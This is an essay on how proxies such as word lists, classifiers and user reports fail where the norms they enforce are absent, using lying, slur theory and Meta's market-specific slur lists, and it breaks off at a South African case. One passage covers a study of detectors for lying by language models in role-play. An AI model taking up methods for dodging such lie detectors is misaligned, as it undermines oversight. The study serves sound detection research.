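# When a Proxy for a Norm Fails Mainly Where the Norm Is Absent

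## What does it mean for a proxy to fail where its norm is absent?

Many wrongs in speech and conduct are hard to observe directly, so the people who enforce rules against them look for something easier to observe. A social media company that wants to remove hate speech searches posts for listed words. A company that wants its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests runs each request through a classifier, a program that scores the text. The listed words and the scores are proxies, or stand-ins, for the wrongs. Every proxy produces errors, and they are rarely spread evenly. A word that is an insult in one country may be an everyday noun in another, where nobody has ever asked for a rule against it. The harm from the errors and the way to fix them depend on whether the errors occur mostly in places like that or in places where people badly want the rule.

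An everyday example is trying to catch lies by checking every statement against the facts and marking the false ones. This would work passably in ordinary conversation, though it would also mark honest mistakes and miss the occasional lie that happens to be true. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes an example of such a lie from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. A prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing this to be false, and it turns out to be true. He lied under the traditional definition of lying, but a fact-checker would have passed his statement.

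The same method fails badly in a theatre or a comedy club. Plays and jokes consist largely of statements the speaker believes to be false, such as an actor's claim to be the Prince of Denmark, and the audience knows it, so almost every mark is wrong. But nobody wants the rule against lying to apply in these settings, and a playgoer who accused the actor of lying would have misunderstood what a play is.

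### The terms

Here, a norm is a rule about what may be said or done that a group of people holds and expects others to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives a similar account, and adds that social pressure keeps such rules in place and that their content varies between cultures. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, put more weight on the pressure and call a behaviour normative when a widely shared, conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. On either account, a norm applies only in some groups or settings. In an example from Leibo and colleagues, the moderator of a company's technical support forum and the moderator of a comedy forum work to different standards.

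A place is any setting where a norm may or may not hold, such as a country, a language community, a social group or, for the norm against lying, a theatre. The scope of a norm is the set of places where it holds. The scope of a proxy is the set of places where it tracks the wrong it stands for, which may differ from the scope of the norm.

A normative category is a class of acts that are wrong under some norm, such as lies, indecency or hate speech. A proxy is an observable feature that people use to detect such a category. Lawmakers have used proxies for centuries. *Regulation by generalization* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2007) starts from what Jeremy Bentham called evidentiary offences, acts that the law punishes because they usually indicate a separate, real wrong. One of Bentham's examples was possessing shipwrecked property with its markings painted over. An honest buyer might paint over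 the markings, but most people who did so were hiding a theft. New York once banned the sale of magazines without covers for a similar reason. Retailers could get their money back for unsold copies by returning only the covers, and dishonest retailers then sold the coverless copies.

A false flag is an item that the proxy marks as a violation although it is not one, like the honest buyer's ship. A miss is a violation that the proxy does not mark, like the stolen ship whose thief left the paintwork alone. Overlap means that places where people do not want the rule account for a larger share of the proxy's errors than of the material. If a third of all posts and a third of the errors come from such places, there is no overlap, even if the proxy is poor.

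### Three places and one word list

A hypothetical platform applies the same word list in three places to catch attacks on a minority. Each place produces 100,000 posts.

| Place | Do people want the rule? | Attacks | Caught | Missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 500 |
| B | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| C | Yes | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

In A, the listed word is a slur and the list works fairly well. In B, the same word is part of ordinary vocabulary and there are no attacks. C has as many attacks as A, but the attackers use other words.

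The list makes 4,700 errors. B accounts for 3,000 of them, or 64%, but only a third of the posts, so this is overlap by the definition above. But the two types of error are concentrated in different places. B holds 86% of the 3,500 false flags and none of the 1,200 misses, while C holds 83% of the misses. A company that looked only at its total error count would correctly conclude that the list fails mainly where nobody needs it, but that conclusion would not help anyone under attack in C, where the list has never caught anything.

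If the company switches off enforcement in B, the 3,000 false flags there disappear. The share of the platform's flags that are correct rises from 19% (800 of 4,300) to 62% (800 of 1,300). The list still catches 800 of the 2,000 attacks. Of the 1,700 errors that remain, 1,000 are misses in C, and all 1,700 are in places where people want the rule. Reducing the misses in C would require a different change, such as adding entries to the list, which would also produce new false flags.

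Better detection of the word would not have helped B either. Schauer and Zeckhauser note that an evidentiary offence can catch an innocent person in two ways. The person may never have done the forbidden thing, or may have done it without committing the underlying wrong. If each risk is 1%, the combined risk is just under 2%. In B, every flag will be false even if the software detects the word perfectly, because all the error comes from inferring an attack from the word.

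### What the errors cost

For Schauer and Zeckhauser the best rule is the one that properly weighs the frequency and consequences of misses against those of false flags. When a rule covers several places, one can write the weighing as a sum over them:

$$L = \sum_p \left( a \, d_p \, M_p + b \, F_p \right)$$

Here L is the total loss and p runs over the places. M is the number of misses in a place, and F is the number of false flags. The weight d is how much people there want the rule, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The constant a is the loss from one miss where people fully want the rule, and b is the loss from one false flag. Where the platform does not enforce the rule, F is zero and every violation counts as a miss.

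The weight d multiplies only the misses, because a false flag removes an innocent post and hurts its writer wherever the platform enforces the rule, whether or not the neighbours care about it. One could let b vary as well, on the ground that people resent wrongful removals more under a rule they never asked for than under one they support. False flags in B would then count as more harmful, which would strengthen the case for stopping enforcement there.

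With a and b both set to 1, and d at 1 in A and C and 0 in B, the loss is 4,700. Stopping enforcement in B brings it down to 1,700. Stopping in A would be a mistake: the 500 false flags would go, but the 800 attacks that the list now catches would get through, and A's part of the loss would rise from 700 to 1,000. In general, enforcement in a place is worth having when

$$a \, d_p \, H_p > b \, F_p$$

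where H is the number of violations that the proxy catches there. In A this holds as long as one false flag costs less than 1.6 misses. In B the left side is zero, and no value of a, however large, can rescue it. In C both sides are zero. The list costs nothing there and achieves nothing.

Overlap therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of error. Where d is zero, a miss adds nothing to the loss, because nobody there wanted the post removed. But correct flags bring no benefit there either, so nothing offsets the harm from false flags, which continues until enforcement stops. Fiction is a harmless case because there is no enforcement. A fact-checker's method would fail badly on novels, but no one removes novels from the shelves for containing falsehoods. A word list that runs automatically on every post in the world, by contrast, is enforced even where the norm is absent.

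One defence of proxies is also weaker in a place like B. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that evidentiary offences seldom catch the truly innocent because people know about them. A traveller who enters the United States with more than 10,000 dollars in cash has ample warning that he must report it, and he gets little sympathy if he knowingly fails to, even when the money was lawfully obtained. But Schauer and Zeckhauser concede that formal notice is often not actual notice, which matters here because someone who uses an ordinary word of her own language has little reason to suspect that it is on a list drawn up elsewhere.

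### Overlap that is true by definition

Some claims that a proxy's failures overlap with its norm's absence are empty because they are true by definition. In *What is Lying?* (2009), Don Fallis argued that to lie is to say what you believe to be false when you believe that the norm "Do not say what you believe to be false" is in effect. A comedian knows that this norm is suspended on stage, so on Fallis's definition nothing she says as part of the act can be a lie. If a fact-checker flags any of those statements as lies, every flag is wrong, and there are no lies for him to miss. These errors follow from the meaning of "lie", so we learn nothing about fact-checking by finding them.

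The same problem arises for any normative category whose definition refers to the local norm. If an act counts as a violation only where a local norm forbids it, then in a place without the norm every flag is false and misses are impossible, whatever the proxy. Even flagging posts by coin toss would produce no correct flags and no misses. The definition doesn't determine how many false flags there are. In the three-place example, a local definition of "attack" would guarantee that B has no misses, but the 3,000 false flags would still depend on how often people in B use the word.

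American obscenity law contains a category of this kind by design. The First Amendment does not protect obscene material. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the jury had judged the material by the contemporary community standards of California, and the U.S. Supreme Court thought the country too big and diverse for one national formula. A work can therefore be obscene in one community and acceptable in another, which the First Amendment Encyclopedia describes as a basic feature of the test, not a "bug". Suppose a company sold the same obscenity filter nationwide. In a community that tolerates everything the filter blocks, all its flags would be legally wrong, and we could know this without examining the filter.

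Such definitions face a moral objection as well as a logical one. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that a lie, in the strict sense, must violate the hearer's right to judge freely, so one cannot lie to a child or to a person who has given up that right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics replied that this definition is too lax because it excludes deceptions that deserve censure. A purely local definition of hate speech is open to the same objection. In a country where the majority sees nothing wrong with abusing a minority, that abuse would not count as hate speech.

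Fallis later revised his definition in a way that partly avoids this problem. One counterexample to the 2009 definition was Mark Antony's line that Brutus is an honourable man. Antony believes this is false and the norm against falsehood is in effect, so by that definition he lies, even though he is being ironic and the crowd understands him. In 2012 Fallis offered two revised versions. One still mentions the norm. The other requires only that the speaker says something he believes to be false and intends to communicate something false by it. Under this second version, or under the traditional definition, which requires an intention to deceive, it is an open question how many lies are told in comedy clubs, and there may be a few. The encyclopedia gives the example of a con artist who, on the traditional definition, lies by joking in a bar that he is a billionaire and that this is why he is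 drinking in such a dive. He hopes his mark will take the joke for a cover story.

### Making the claim testable

Evidence could refute a claim of overlap once the definition of the category doesn't refer to the local norm and someone measures demand for the rule separately from the violations.

Social scientists have tools for the first condition. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) distinguish a broad concept, the explicit definition that narrows it down, and the instrument that measures it, which keeps disputes about the definition separate from disputes about the instrument. In these terms, the proxy is the instrument, and the normative category needs its own explicit definition. They also warn that an instrument valid in one context may not be valid in another, so its users have to check it again each time they move it. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues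 (2026) describe researchers who skip this check and name a convenient computed quantity after the social concept they care about, though it may mostly reflect topic, style or dialect. Place B is an extreme case because the listed word there carries information about which language the writer speaks but none about hostility.

Hate speech can be defined without mentioning local norms. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) gives such a definition as a pattern: text that refers to a target group, meaning the people the hateful act is aimed at, and conveys hatred toward that group. Readers still have to know what words mean locally to apply it, but a word's local meaning is different from a local norm. The flags in B are false because the word conveys no hatred there, and they would be false even if everyone in B wanted a rule against hate speech.

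Two recent treatments of lying by AI systems show how much the definition matters. Anthropic, in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), applies honesty norms only to sincere assertions, so Claude does not violate them by saying false things in a role that a user has asked it to play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues instead count a model as lying whenever it contradicts what it would say by default as a helpful assistant, even in role-play, because users meet the same false content whatever the reason for it. They had three language models answer factual questions, both as ordinary assistants and in 15 roles such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. They tested eight existing lie detectors, which look for signs of lying in a model's internal states. Many of these failed on the role-played falsehoods, especially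 when true and false answers both appeared under the same role.

Suppose a detector stays silent while a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat. The silence is correct by Anthropic's standard but a miss by that of von Klinski and colleagues. Their definition does not depend on whether the honesty norm holds in role-play, so the detectors could have passed, and their failure is a finding. It would support the claim that detectors fail where the norm is absent only if separate evidence showed that users do not want the norm in role-play. The safety argument behind the definition suggests that some users do want it there.

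The other condition, demand, has to be measured by asking people questions instead of counting posts. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe an account on which people prefer to conform to a norm if they believe that others will follow it and that others think it ought to be followed. Researchers can ask about both beliefs in a survey without mentioning the word list or its flags. People within a place will often disagree, and then the value of d is itself in dispute.

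Suppose researchers re-examine B with a fixed definition of an attack and find 400 attacks that everyone had overlooked, 250 of which contain the listed word. The list now has 250 correct flags in B, 2,750 false ones and 150 misses. If the survey shows that nobody in B wants the rule, the 150 misses still add nothing to the loss, but they appear in the table, and a critic who thinks the victims' wishes should count for more can say how much more. If the survey shows that people in B want the rule as much as people in A do, the misses count in full and B's errors no longer count towards overlap. Since people in A and C want the rule too, the claim that the list fails mainly where nobody wants the rule is then false.

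## Why would a proxy and a norm run out in the same places?

A poor proxy does not necessarily make most of its errors where people don't want the rule. Suppose ten countries produce 1,000 posts each, and people in six of them want a certain rule. A proxy for the rule also works in six countries, though not necessarily the same six. It makes 10 errors in each of those and 50 in each of the other four, for a total of 260. If the proxy works in exactly the six countries that want the rule, 200 of the errors (77%) fall in the four that don't. Those four produce only 40% of the posts, so the errors are concentrated there. If the proxy instead works in all four countries that don't want the rule and in only two that do, the four account for 40 errors, or 15%. If chance decides where the proxy works, their expected share of the errors is 40%, the same as their share of the posts.

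Anyone who claims that overlap is common therefore has to explain what ties the scope of a proxy to the scope of a norm. Three explanations are plausible. The norm may create the wrong, so the act is harmless where the norm is absent. The people who hold the norm may produce the signal the proxy picks up, for instance by reporting posts. Or the same people may have written both the rule and the word list that stands in for it.

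### When the ban itself makes a word offensive

Philosophers of language disagree about why slurs offend, but one of their explanations would produce the overlap directly. In 2013 Luvell Anderson and Ernest Lepore proposed that a slur means the same as the neutral name for a group and offends only because the word is prohibited. They wrote that its uses are offensive "to whomever these prohibitions matter" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language*). If this view, which its supporters call prohibitionism, is right, a slur should not offend where nobody has prohibited it. A word list would still flag it there, and all those flags would be false.

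The main evidence for prohibitionism comes from quotation. Lepore and Stone, in *Pejorative Tone*, point out that the number of letters in a word has nothing to do with its meaning. If a slur offended because of its meaning, a sentence that only counted its letters should be harmless, but people object to it anyway. A ban on the word easily explains the objection, since it covers every use. Hom (2025), in *Inflammatory Content*, explains it instead by saying that a slur in almost any sentence makes listeners sort people as a racist would, and that they may also suspect the speaker of using the quotation as cover.

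Anderson and Lepore argue that the people a word names can prohibit it by consensus, as part of their right to decide what others call them. On this view, the word would not be banned in a country where no members of the group live. But Lepore and Stone observe that people who accept such a prohibition take it to apply universally, and even retroactively, so they will not agree that the word is harmless abroad just because nobody there has banned it. If they run a platform, they have a motive to enforce the ban even in places where it matters to no one else.

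Critics reply that prohibitionism gets the order wrong, since people ban a word because something was already wrong with it. Hom (2008), in *The Semantics of Racial Epithets*, argues that the wrong lies in the word's meaning, which depends on the stereotypes and discriminatory practices of a racist institution. Roughly, to call someone by a slur is to say that he ought to suffer certain treatment because of the bad qualities his group supposedly has. The speaker need not know any of this, just as people can use "water" competently while knowing almost nothing about its chemistry.

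On Hom's account, a slur keeps derogating for as long as the racist institution behind it survives, whether or not anyone objects. Such institutions presumably thrive where few people object, so the account implies nearly the opposite of overlap. A word list would be quite accurate where the majority would be happiest without it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes derogation from offence. A slur at a Ku Klux Klan rally derogates Black people even if none of them are there to take offence.

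Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, associates Geoffrey Nunberg and Renée Bolinger, among others, with a different account, on which a speaker who picks a slur when a neutral name is available reveals her attitudes or affiliations. But where the local vocabulary has no neutral name, a speaker who uses the only word she knows reveals very little. Antony herself attributes the offence to history. On her account, a slur is typically a name that outsiders gave to a group while dominating it, and it hurts because hearers recognise it as such a name.

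These accounts give different answers for a word that travels:

| Source of the offence or harm | A foreign word that happens to sound the same | A slur borrowed by people who have no dealings with the group | A slur that everyone uses where the group is oppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban (Anderson and Lepore) | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Its meaning (Hom) | Harmless | Harmful only while racist practices still determine its meaning | Harmful |
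| What the choice reveals (Nunberg, Bolinger) | Harmless | Harmless if they know no other name | Harmless if there is no other name |
| Its history (Antony) | Harmless | Offensive to hearers who know the history | Offensive to hearers who know the history |

*Slurs, synonymy, and taboo* (2022) offers a compromise in which the taboo is part of the slur's conventional meaning. A community that borrowed the word without the taboo would then in effect have a different word with the same spelling.

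The accounts agree that a foreign word isn't a slur just because it sounds like one. Hom's example is a common Mandarin filler word, used like "uh", that resembles the N-word. A filter that matched sounds would flag it constantly in Mandarin conversation, and you don't need a theory of slurs to see that the flags would be wrong. The reverse error occurs with another of Hom's examples, "Monday", which some American racists use as code for the N-word. A list that matches sounds or spellings will miss it in a country where the norm is strong.

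The last column matters most for enforcement. Antony discusses *Huckleberry Finn*, which is set in Missouri before the Civil War. If Mark Twain recorded the local speech accurately, the N-word was the common name for Black people there, and Huck would have learned it that way. A word list used in that town would have produced only false flags on the ban account, and probably on the choice account too. On Hom's account the flags would have been correct, because slavery was part of the institution that gave the word its meaning.

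Daniel Whiting raised the general problem for prohibitionism in 2013. Where nearly everyone is prejudiced and the targets have absorbed the prejudice, nobody may object to a slur, yet it may still derogate them. A prohibitionist could answer that enslaved people did object but could not safely show it. In that case, the norm did exist among people whom nobody consulted.

Bans, or something like them, clearly affect how a word sounds. Antony cites the decline of "Negro", which began with a speech by the activist Stokely Carmichael in 1966. In a 1968 poll, more than two-thirds of Black Americans still preferred the term, but by 1974 a majority preferred "Black", and the Associated Press and the *New York Times* dropped "Negro" in the same decade. The word still referred to the same people. This somewhat supports prohibitionism, but Carmichael argued that the word implied inferiority, which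 was a reason to object to it before any ban existed.

So a ban can produce overlap if the rule is meant to prevent offence. If the rule is meant to stop people from degrading a group, the absence of a ban proves little about whether the rule is needed. Even when the aim is to prevent offence, the overlap can fail online. A platform that stopped flagging a word in posts from one country would spare the writers there, but readers elsewhere could still see the posts and be offended.

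### When the people who object produce the signal

Some proxies count reactions instead of words. A platform may review a post once enough users have reported it, and a regulator may look into a programme after complaints. Only people who object send these reports and complaints, so there are none where nobody objects. Where the norm is absent, such a proxy misses every violation, but it also makes no false flags, unlike a word list that runs everywhere. If people there do not want the rule, nobody has to switch the proxy off.

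Theories that define a norm by a pattern of sanctions, meaning expressions of approval or disapproval, strengthen this link further. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) requires that people reproduce the pattern because of precedent and that it extend across a large group who are mostly strangers to one another, so a habit of disapproval within one family is too narrow to make a norm.

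User reports are only one kind of sanction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists others, from body language and gossip to ostracism and physical violence. If reports were the only kind, a place without reports would have no norm, and the proxy and the norm would again run out in the same places by definition. Leibo and colleagues (2024) add that what counts as disapproval depends on convention. They retell how the anthropologist Briggs, while living with Inuit people in the far north of Canada, misunderstood their repeated warnings against public displays of emotion. A company that counts clicks on a report button could similarly miss disapproval in a community where people show it by complaining to their friends.

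Fear breaks the link more seriously. The expected number of reports in a place is roughly

$$R = A \times n \times q \times r$$

where A is the number of attacks, n the number of people who see each one, q the share of them who object, and r the chance that someone who objects will report it. Suppose that each of three places has 1,000 attacks and that 100 people see each attack. In the first place half of them object and 2% of those who object file a report, so the company receives about 1,000 reports. In the second only the target group objects. It makes up 5% of viewers, and because its members fear reprisals, only one in a thousand of them reports what he sees. The company receives about 5 reports. In the third nobody objects, and it receives none.

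The second and third places look almost the same to the company, because both have as many attacks as the first and hardly any reports. But the lack of reports comes from indifference in one and from a small, frightened group in the other, perhaps one in a position like that of the Rohingya in Myanmar. Because the number of reports is a product of factors, a low number doesn't show which factor is low.

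Silence may also weaken the norm itself. In the theory of Leibo and colleagues, a sanction puts pressure on the offender and shows everyone else who hears of it what the group considers appropriate, and newcomers learn the local norms largely by watching such episodes. If victims are too afraid to complain, newcomers see abuse pass without comment and have little reason to think that anyone minds. One person who starts to object sets only a weak precedent, so the theory implies that changing the pattern takes collective action, which is hard to organise across a whole society.

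The problem is worse when the majority approves of the abuse. Norms can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge, and people may then disapprove of anyone who defends the minority. Users would report the defenders' posts and not the abuse. Some researchers have trained classifiers on records of sanctions in computational models of norms. A platform that trained one on user reports would get a classifier that reproduced the majority's judgements, including its hostility.

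### When the same people made the rule and the list

The people who compile a word list usually hold the norm it serves. They include words they have heard used as insults in the languages they speak, and they judge for themselves which uses are hostile. The people who label posts to train a classifier do much the same. The resulting list or classifier will probably work best in the community it came from and get worse in communities less like it. If the norm also belongs mainly to that community, the proxy will fail mainly where the norm is absent.

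People who compile a list of slurs can make mistakes even for their own community, because people who hold a norm against slurs do not always recognise one. Antony recalls a neighbour in North Carolina who told her and her Jewish husband how he had bargained down a seller, using a verb made from the word "Jew". He noticed the connection only as he spoke, and apologised profusely. Antony had grown up using a common word for cheating without knowing that it was a slur against the Romani. If she or the neighbour had compiled a list at the time, it would have missed these words, even though both of them wanted the rule in their community.

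Because of gaps like these, Lepore and Stone think that powerful people should be very sceptical of their own intuitions about slurs aimed at others, and that the target group's judgement carries more weight. Some platforms try to collect local knowledge. Meta, for example, keeps separate slur lists for different markets, but a list compiled in the right country can still come from people outside the target group.

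A shared origin also affects word lists and classifiers differently. A list of English words matches a post in another language only when a word happens to have the same spelling, so most of its failures there are misses. A classifier returns a score for any text, including text in a language its makers never considered, so it can produce false flags as well as misses. The company can use the classifier even in places where its scores are unreliable because its makers live elsewhere.

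### Four combinations of scope

Suppose that N is the set of places where people hold the norm and T the set of places where the proxy tracks the wrong. Most errors fall outside T. For them to fall outside N as well, the proxy must work wherever the norm holds and fail somewhere beyond it:

$$N \subseteq T, \quad \text{with some places outside } T$$

In practice a rough fit is enough. Calling a norm or a proxy narrow if its scope leaves out some places, and wide if it covers them all, gives four combinations:

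| | Narrow proxy | Wide proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow norm | Overlap, if the two cover the same places | Accurate detection of acts that some communities accept |
| Wide norm | People who want the rule go unprotected | No overlap, because the norm is absent nowhere |

A program that recognises naked bodies in photographs is close to a wide proxy for a narrow norm. It should work about equally well on pictures from any beach, but some communities don't mind nudity on beaches. If "nudity" refers only to what the picture shows, the program's flags in those communities are correct but unwelcome. The communities would be objecting to the rule, so a more accurate program wouldn't resolve their objection.

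The norm against threatening to kill one's neighbours is among the widest norms. If a platform looks for such threats with a list of English phrases, it will miss most threats in other languages, and each miss leaves someone without protection they want. Software that compares uploaded pictures with known images of child abuse is a wide proxy for a wide norm, because it works the same way in every country and hardly any community would tolerate the images. The software still makes errors, but nobody can dismiss them on the grounds that they occur where the rule is unwanted.

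A norm and a proxy can both be narrow without covering mainly the same places. In the ten-country example, both cover six countries in every version, but the share of errors in places without the norm ranges from 15% to 77%. A company's list could work mainly where people do not care and fail mainly where they do.

The shared origin of a rule and a list of insults explains why the list is narrow, but not how far the rule extends. A list that works at home may fail abroad because people there don't want the rule, or because they want it just as much but use different insults. Only the first case is overlap, where the list's makers can leave the other countries alone. The failure looks the same in both cases, so they would have to ask the people abroad to find out which it is.

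### Rules that outlast their reasons

Frederick Schauer, the co-author of the work on evidentiary offences, analysed an older, legal version of this problem in his 1991 book *Playing by the Rules*. A rule generalises, so it never fits its purpose exactly. If a restaurant bans dogs to prevent disturbance, the rule is over-inclusive because it excludes quiet dogs, and under-inclusive because it admits noisy people. These errors correspond to a proxy's false flags and misses, respectively.

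According to an old maxim, a law ceases when the reason for it ceases. By this maxim, a ban like New York's on coverless magazines should not apply in a state where retailers had to return whole copies for a refund, because a missing cover would not be a sign of fraud there. The same reasoning would exempt a whole country from a word list if the listed word is an everyday noun there.

Schauer defends applying a rule even in some cases where it doesn't serve its purpose. If officials could set a rule aside whenever they thought its purpose didn't call for it, they would be applying the purpose, and the rule would add little. Sticking to the rule lets people predict what officials will do, limits officials' power, and saves them from working out the purpose each time. Officials can also misjudge whether the purpose still applies, and a legislature may prefer the known errors of a rule to the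 unknown errors of their judgement.

These arguments are weaker against exempting a whole place than against making exceptions case by case. A platform can announce in advance that a word is not on the list for a given country. Its moderators then apply the exemption as mechanically as they applied the list, and users can predict the result at least as well as before.

Lepore and Stone describe two ways of fitting a ban on a symbol to its purpose. Germany prohibits the display of Nazi symbols except for purposes such as research and education. In the United States, where the First Amendment leaves less room for such bans, Virginia prohibits burning a cross only when the intention is to threaten or intimidate. The German approach keeps the symbol as the proxy and lists the exceptions in advance. Virginia's officials have to decide in each case whether the wrong itself, the intention to threaten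 or intimidate, is present. They should flag fewer innocent acts as a result, but more is left to their judgement.

Schauer's remaining concern is about power. Someone has to decide that the reason for a rule no longer applies in a place, and a rule can lack local support even where there is a good reason for it. Where the listed word is an everyday noun, the rule protects nobody. The white majority in antebellum Missouri would not have wanted a rule against the N-word either, but the people such a rule is meant to protect lived there. An exemption based on the majority's wishes would cover both places.

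## How does a global platform decide where a word counts as a slur?

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tries to decide in advance where a word should be banned. It forbids slurs everywhere but keeps a separate list of them for each market, a combination of countries and languages or dialects. The company explained this in 2021 to the Oversight Board, which reviews its rulings on individual posts. According to the Board's *South Africa slurs*, the company said it keeps separate lists because a word can be a slur in some places and not in others.

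Separate lists for each market bring the proxy closer to where the norm applies, but only to the extent that the market's borders match the norm's. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) gives the example of a Southern Cone market, which covers Spanish-language posts from Argentina, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay. Other lists have covered a "Sub-Saharan market" and "Swahili markets". If a word is a slur in one country and harmless in a neighbour in the same market, it goes on the list for both or for neither.

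### Two definitions of a slur

In 2022 Meta defined a slur as an inherently offensive word that people use as an insult for a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or national origin. According to the Oversight Board's *Political dispute ahead of Turkish elections* (2023), the company redefined a slur on 25 May 2023 as a word that inherently creates "an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" for people with such a characteristic, often because of its links to past discrimination, oppression or violence. Meta's current *Hateful Conduct* policy keeps the newer definition.

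The old definition depended on offence. The Oversight Board objected that people disagree about what is offensive, and that international human rights law does not give people a right to be protected from offensive speech. The new definition is closer to Antony's historical account of slurs. It also makes overlap easier to test. A word can intimidate a minority in a place where the majority sees nothing wrong with it, and under the new definition an attack with that word is still a violation.

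Both definitions contain the word "inherently", which fits badly with separate lists for each market, because a word that was intimidating by nature would be intimidating in all of them. In practice, Meta's teams examine how people in one market use the word and what they take it to mean.

### From a word to a list

Before Meta lists a word, its regional teams use news articles and academic studies to research what the word means locally, how people use it there and how common it is on the platforms. They must collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content that contain the word. Policy staff then check the proposal against the company's rules. This review should narrow the proxy more than any other step, because it tests whether the word indicates hostility in that market.

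If 30 of 50 randomly chosen posts containing a word are attacks, the true share is probably between 46% and 74%. This estimate is rough, but 50 posts are enough to keep an everyday noun off a slur list, since almost none of the posts containing it would be attacks. But Meta has not published the minimum share needed to list a word, and posts collected during an election campaign may be a poor guide to how the word is used a year later.

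Every post in the sample also contains the word, so Meta can use the sample to estimate false flags but not how many attacks use other words. In the three-place example, 50 posts from B would have kept the word off B's list, but no such sample would have revealed the attacks in C. To find missing words, Meta relies on its regional teams, suggestions from civil-society groups and its own analysis of new variants. Caution about false flags can also lead a platform to miss attacks. According to the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), Meta left "murzyn", a Polish word for Black people, off its list in 2023 partly because it resembles other words, and a majority of the Board later judged it a slur.

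The lists are confidential, but Meta has shown them to the Oversight Board. The Board found that many entries in the early 2023 versions, across markets, were questionable as hate speech or looked more like ordinary insults. Some members also worried that many hateful terms they expected to see were missing. The lists ran to several pages for some markets and were much shorter for others. A short list may mean that a market has few slurs or that Meta has searched less thoroughly there.

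### From a list to a post

Once a word is on a list, location matters less, because Meta assigns posts to reviewers by both language and country but generally gives language more weight. If a market does not cover a post's language, a "catch all" rule sends the post to the markets where that language is most relevant. A French post written in Argentina therefore goes to reviewers for the French markets. They can read it, but the rule makes the proxy broader, because they may apply their own markets' lists and usage to a conversation between people in Buenos Aires.

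Meta's software also flags a post as potentially violating in every market's queue when the post contains a slur from one market's list but is otherwise in a different language. In a place like B, where the word is an ordinary noun, this should do no harm as long as the software recognises the noun as part of the language around it. But many people mix languages in a single sentence, and the software would flag them more often than people who keep to one language. In the Oversight Board's *The Most Important Thing Was to Show That Systems Within Platforms Actually* (2026), Angela Minayo of Article 19 Eastern Africa, a free-expression group, explains that Kenyans often use vernacular words without necessarily meaning anything bad by them.

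The flag is also hard to reconcile with what Meta told the Oversight Board in 2021, which was that a word on a market's list is forbidden in that market and that the company would decide separately whether to list it elsewhere. The Board still found it unclear how enforcement worked in practice. In 2022 it asked Meta to publish when and where it enforces the ban, including whether the ban covers posts about a region that come from outside it. In August of that year, Meta described the routing and the flags, but did not say whether a reviewer should apply the other market's list or her own.

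The reviewer may leave a slur up if the user is condemning it, reporting on it, discussing it, applying it to himself, or using it in another meaning or in an explicitly positive way. These exceptions narrow the proxy. But if the context is missing and no exception clearly applies, Meta errs towards treating the post as a violation, which widens it again. Suppose that a share p of the posts without context are attacks. With a, b and d as in the earlier loss formula, removing these posts is worthwhile when

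$$a \, d \, p > b \, (1 - p)$$

Suppose removing a post that isn't an attack is as bad as leaving up one that is. If people fully want the rule, removing posts that contain the word is justified only when more than half of them are attacks. If people only half want the rule, the share must exceed two-thirds. Meta describes a single default and no adjustment for differences in how much people want the rule.

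Finally, the annual audit narrows the lists again. Regional and operational staff decide whether each word is still offensive enough to stay. Until they do, the lists keep producing false flags.

### What has changed since 2022

Meta has revised parts of this procedure, mostly in response to the Board. According to Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), which the company updated in June 2025, staff now do extra audits around elections and crises. Meta says in its progress report for the second half of 2025 that it has also begun to involve its Trusted Partners, outside organisations that advise it on local context.

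| | Meta's 2022 description | Later practice |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a slur | Inherently offensive and used as an insult | Inherently creates an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation |
| Method of the audit | Staff decide whether the word is still offensive | Staff first examine its history and use, and study a sample of posts only if it still fits the definition |
| Timing of audits | Every year | Every year, with extra audits around elections and crises |
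| Outside advice | Meta asks civil-society groups for input | Meta asks Trusted Partners in high-risk countries for words to add, and consults them on contested ones |
| Finding violations | Software flags listed words | More reliance on user reports since January 2025, except in countries in crisis |

Meta tried the new audit method on its Turkish list in 2023. It had conceded to the Oversight Board that the old process was poorly documented and that staff applied it inconsistently. The 2022 page still gives the old definition, but Meta has promised to rewrite the page after the current audit.

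In its later accounts, Meta mentions no change to the routing by language, the flags across markets or the default for posts without context. It told the Board that the 2023 definition did not change its instructions to reviewers. Meta has therefore done more to improve the lists than to limit where reviewers apply them. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company is starting to use more advanced AI systems for enforcement. These may judge context better than a word match can, but someone still has to tell them where each word is a slur.

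### South Africa: a word that belonged on the list

In May 2021, a Facebook user argued in a public group that poverty had grown among Black South Africans since 1994. The post ended by using the N-word and a word the Oversight Board writes as "k***ir" to insult Black people who felt at home among white people. Both words were on Meta's slur list for the Sub-Saharan market. Meta considered the second the country's most charged epithet, one that white South Africans had long used to degrade Black people. A user reported the post, and a moderator removed it.

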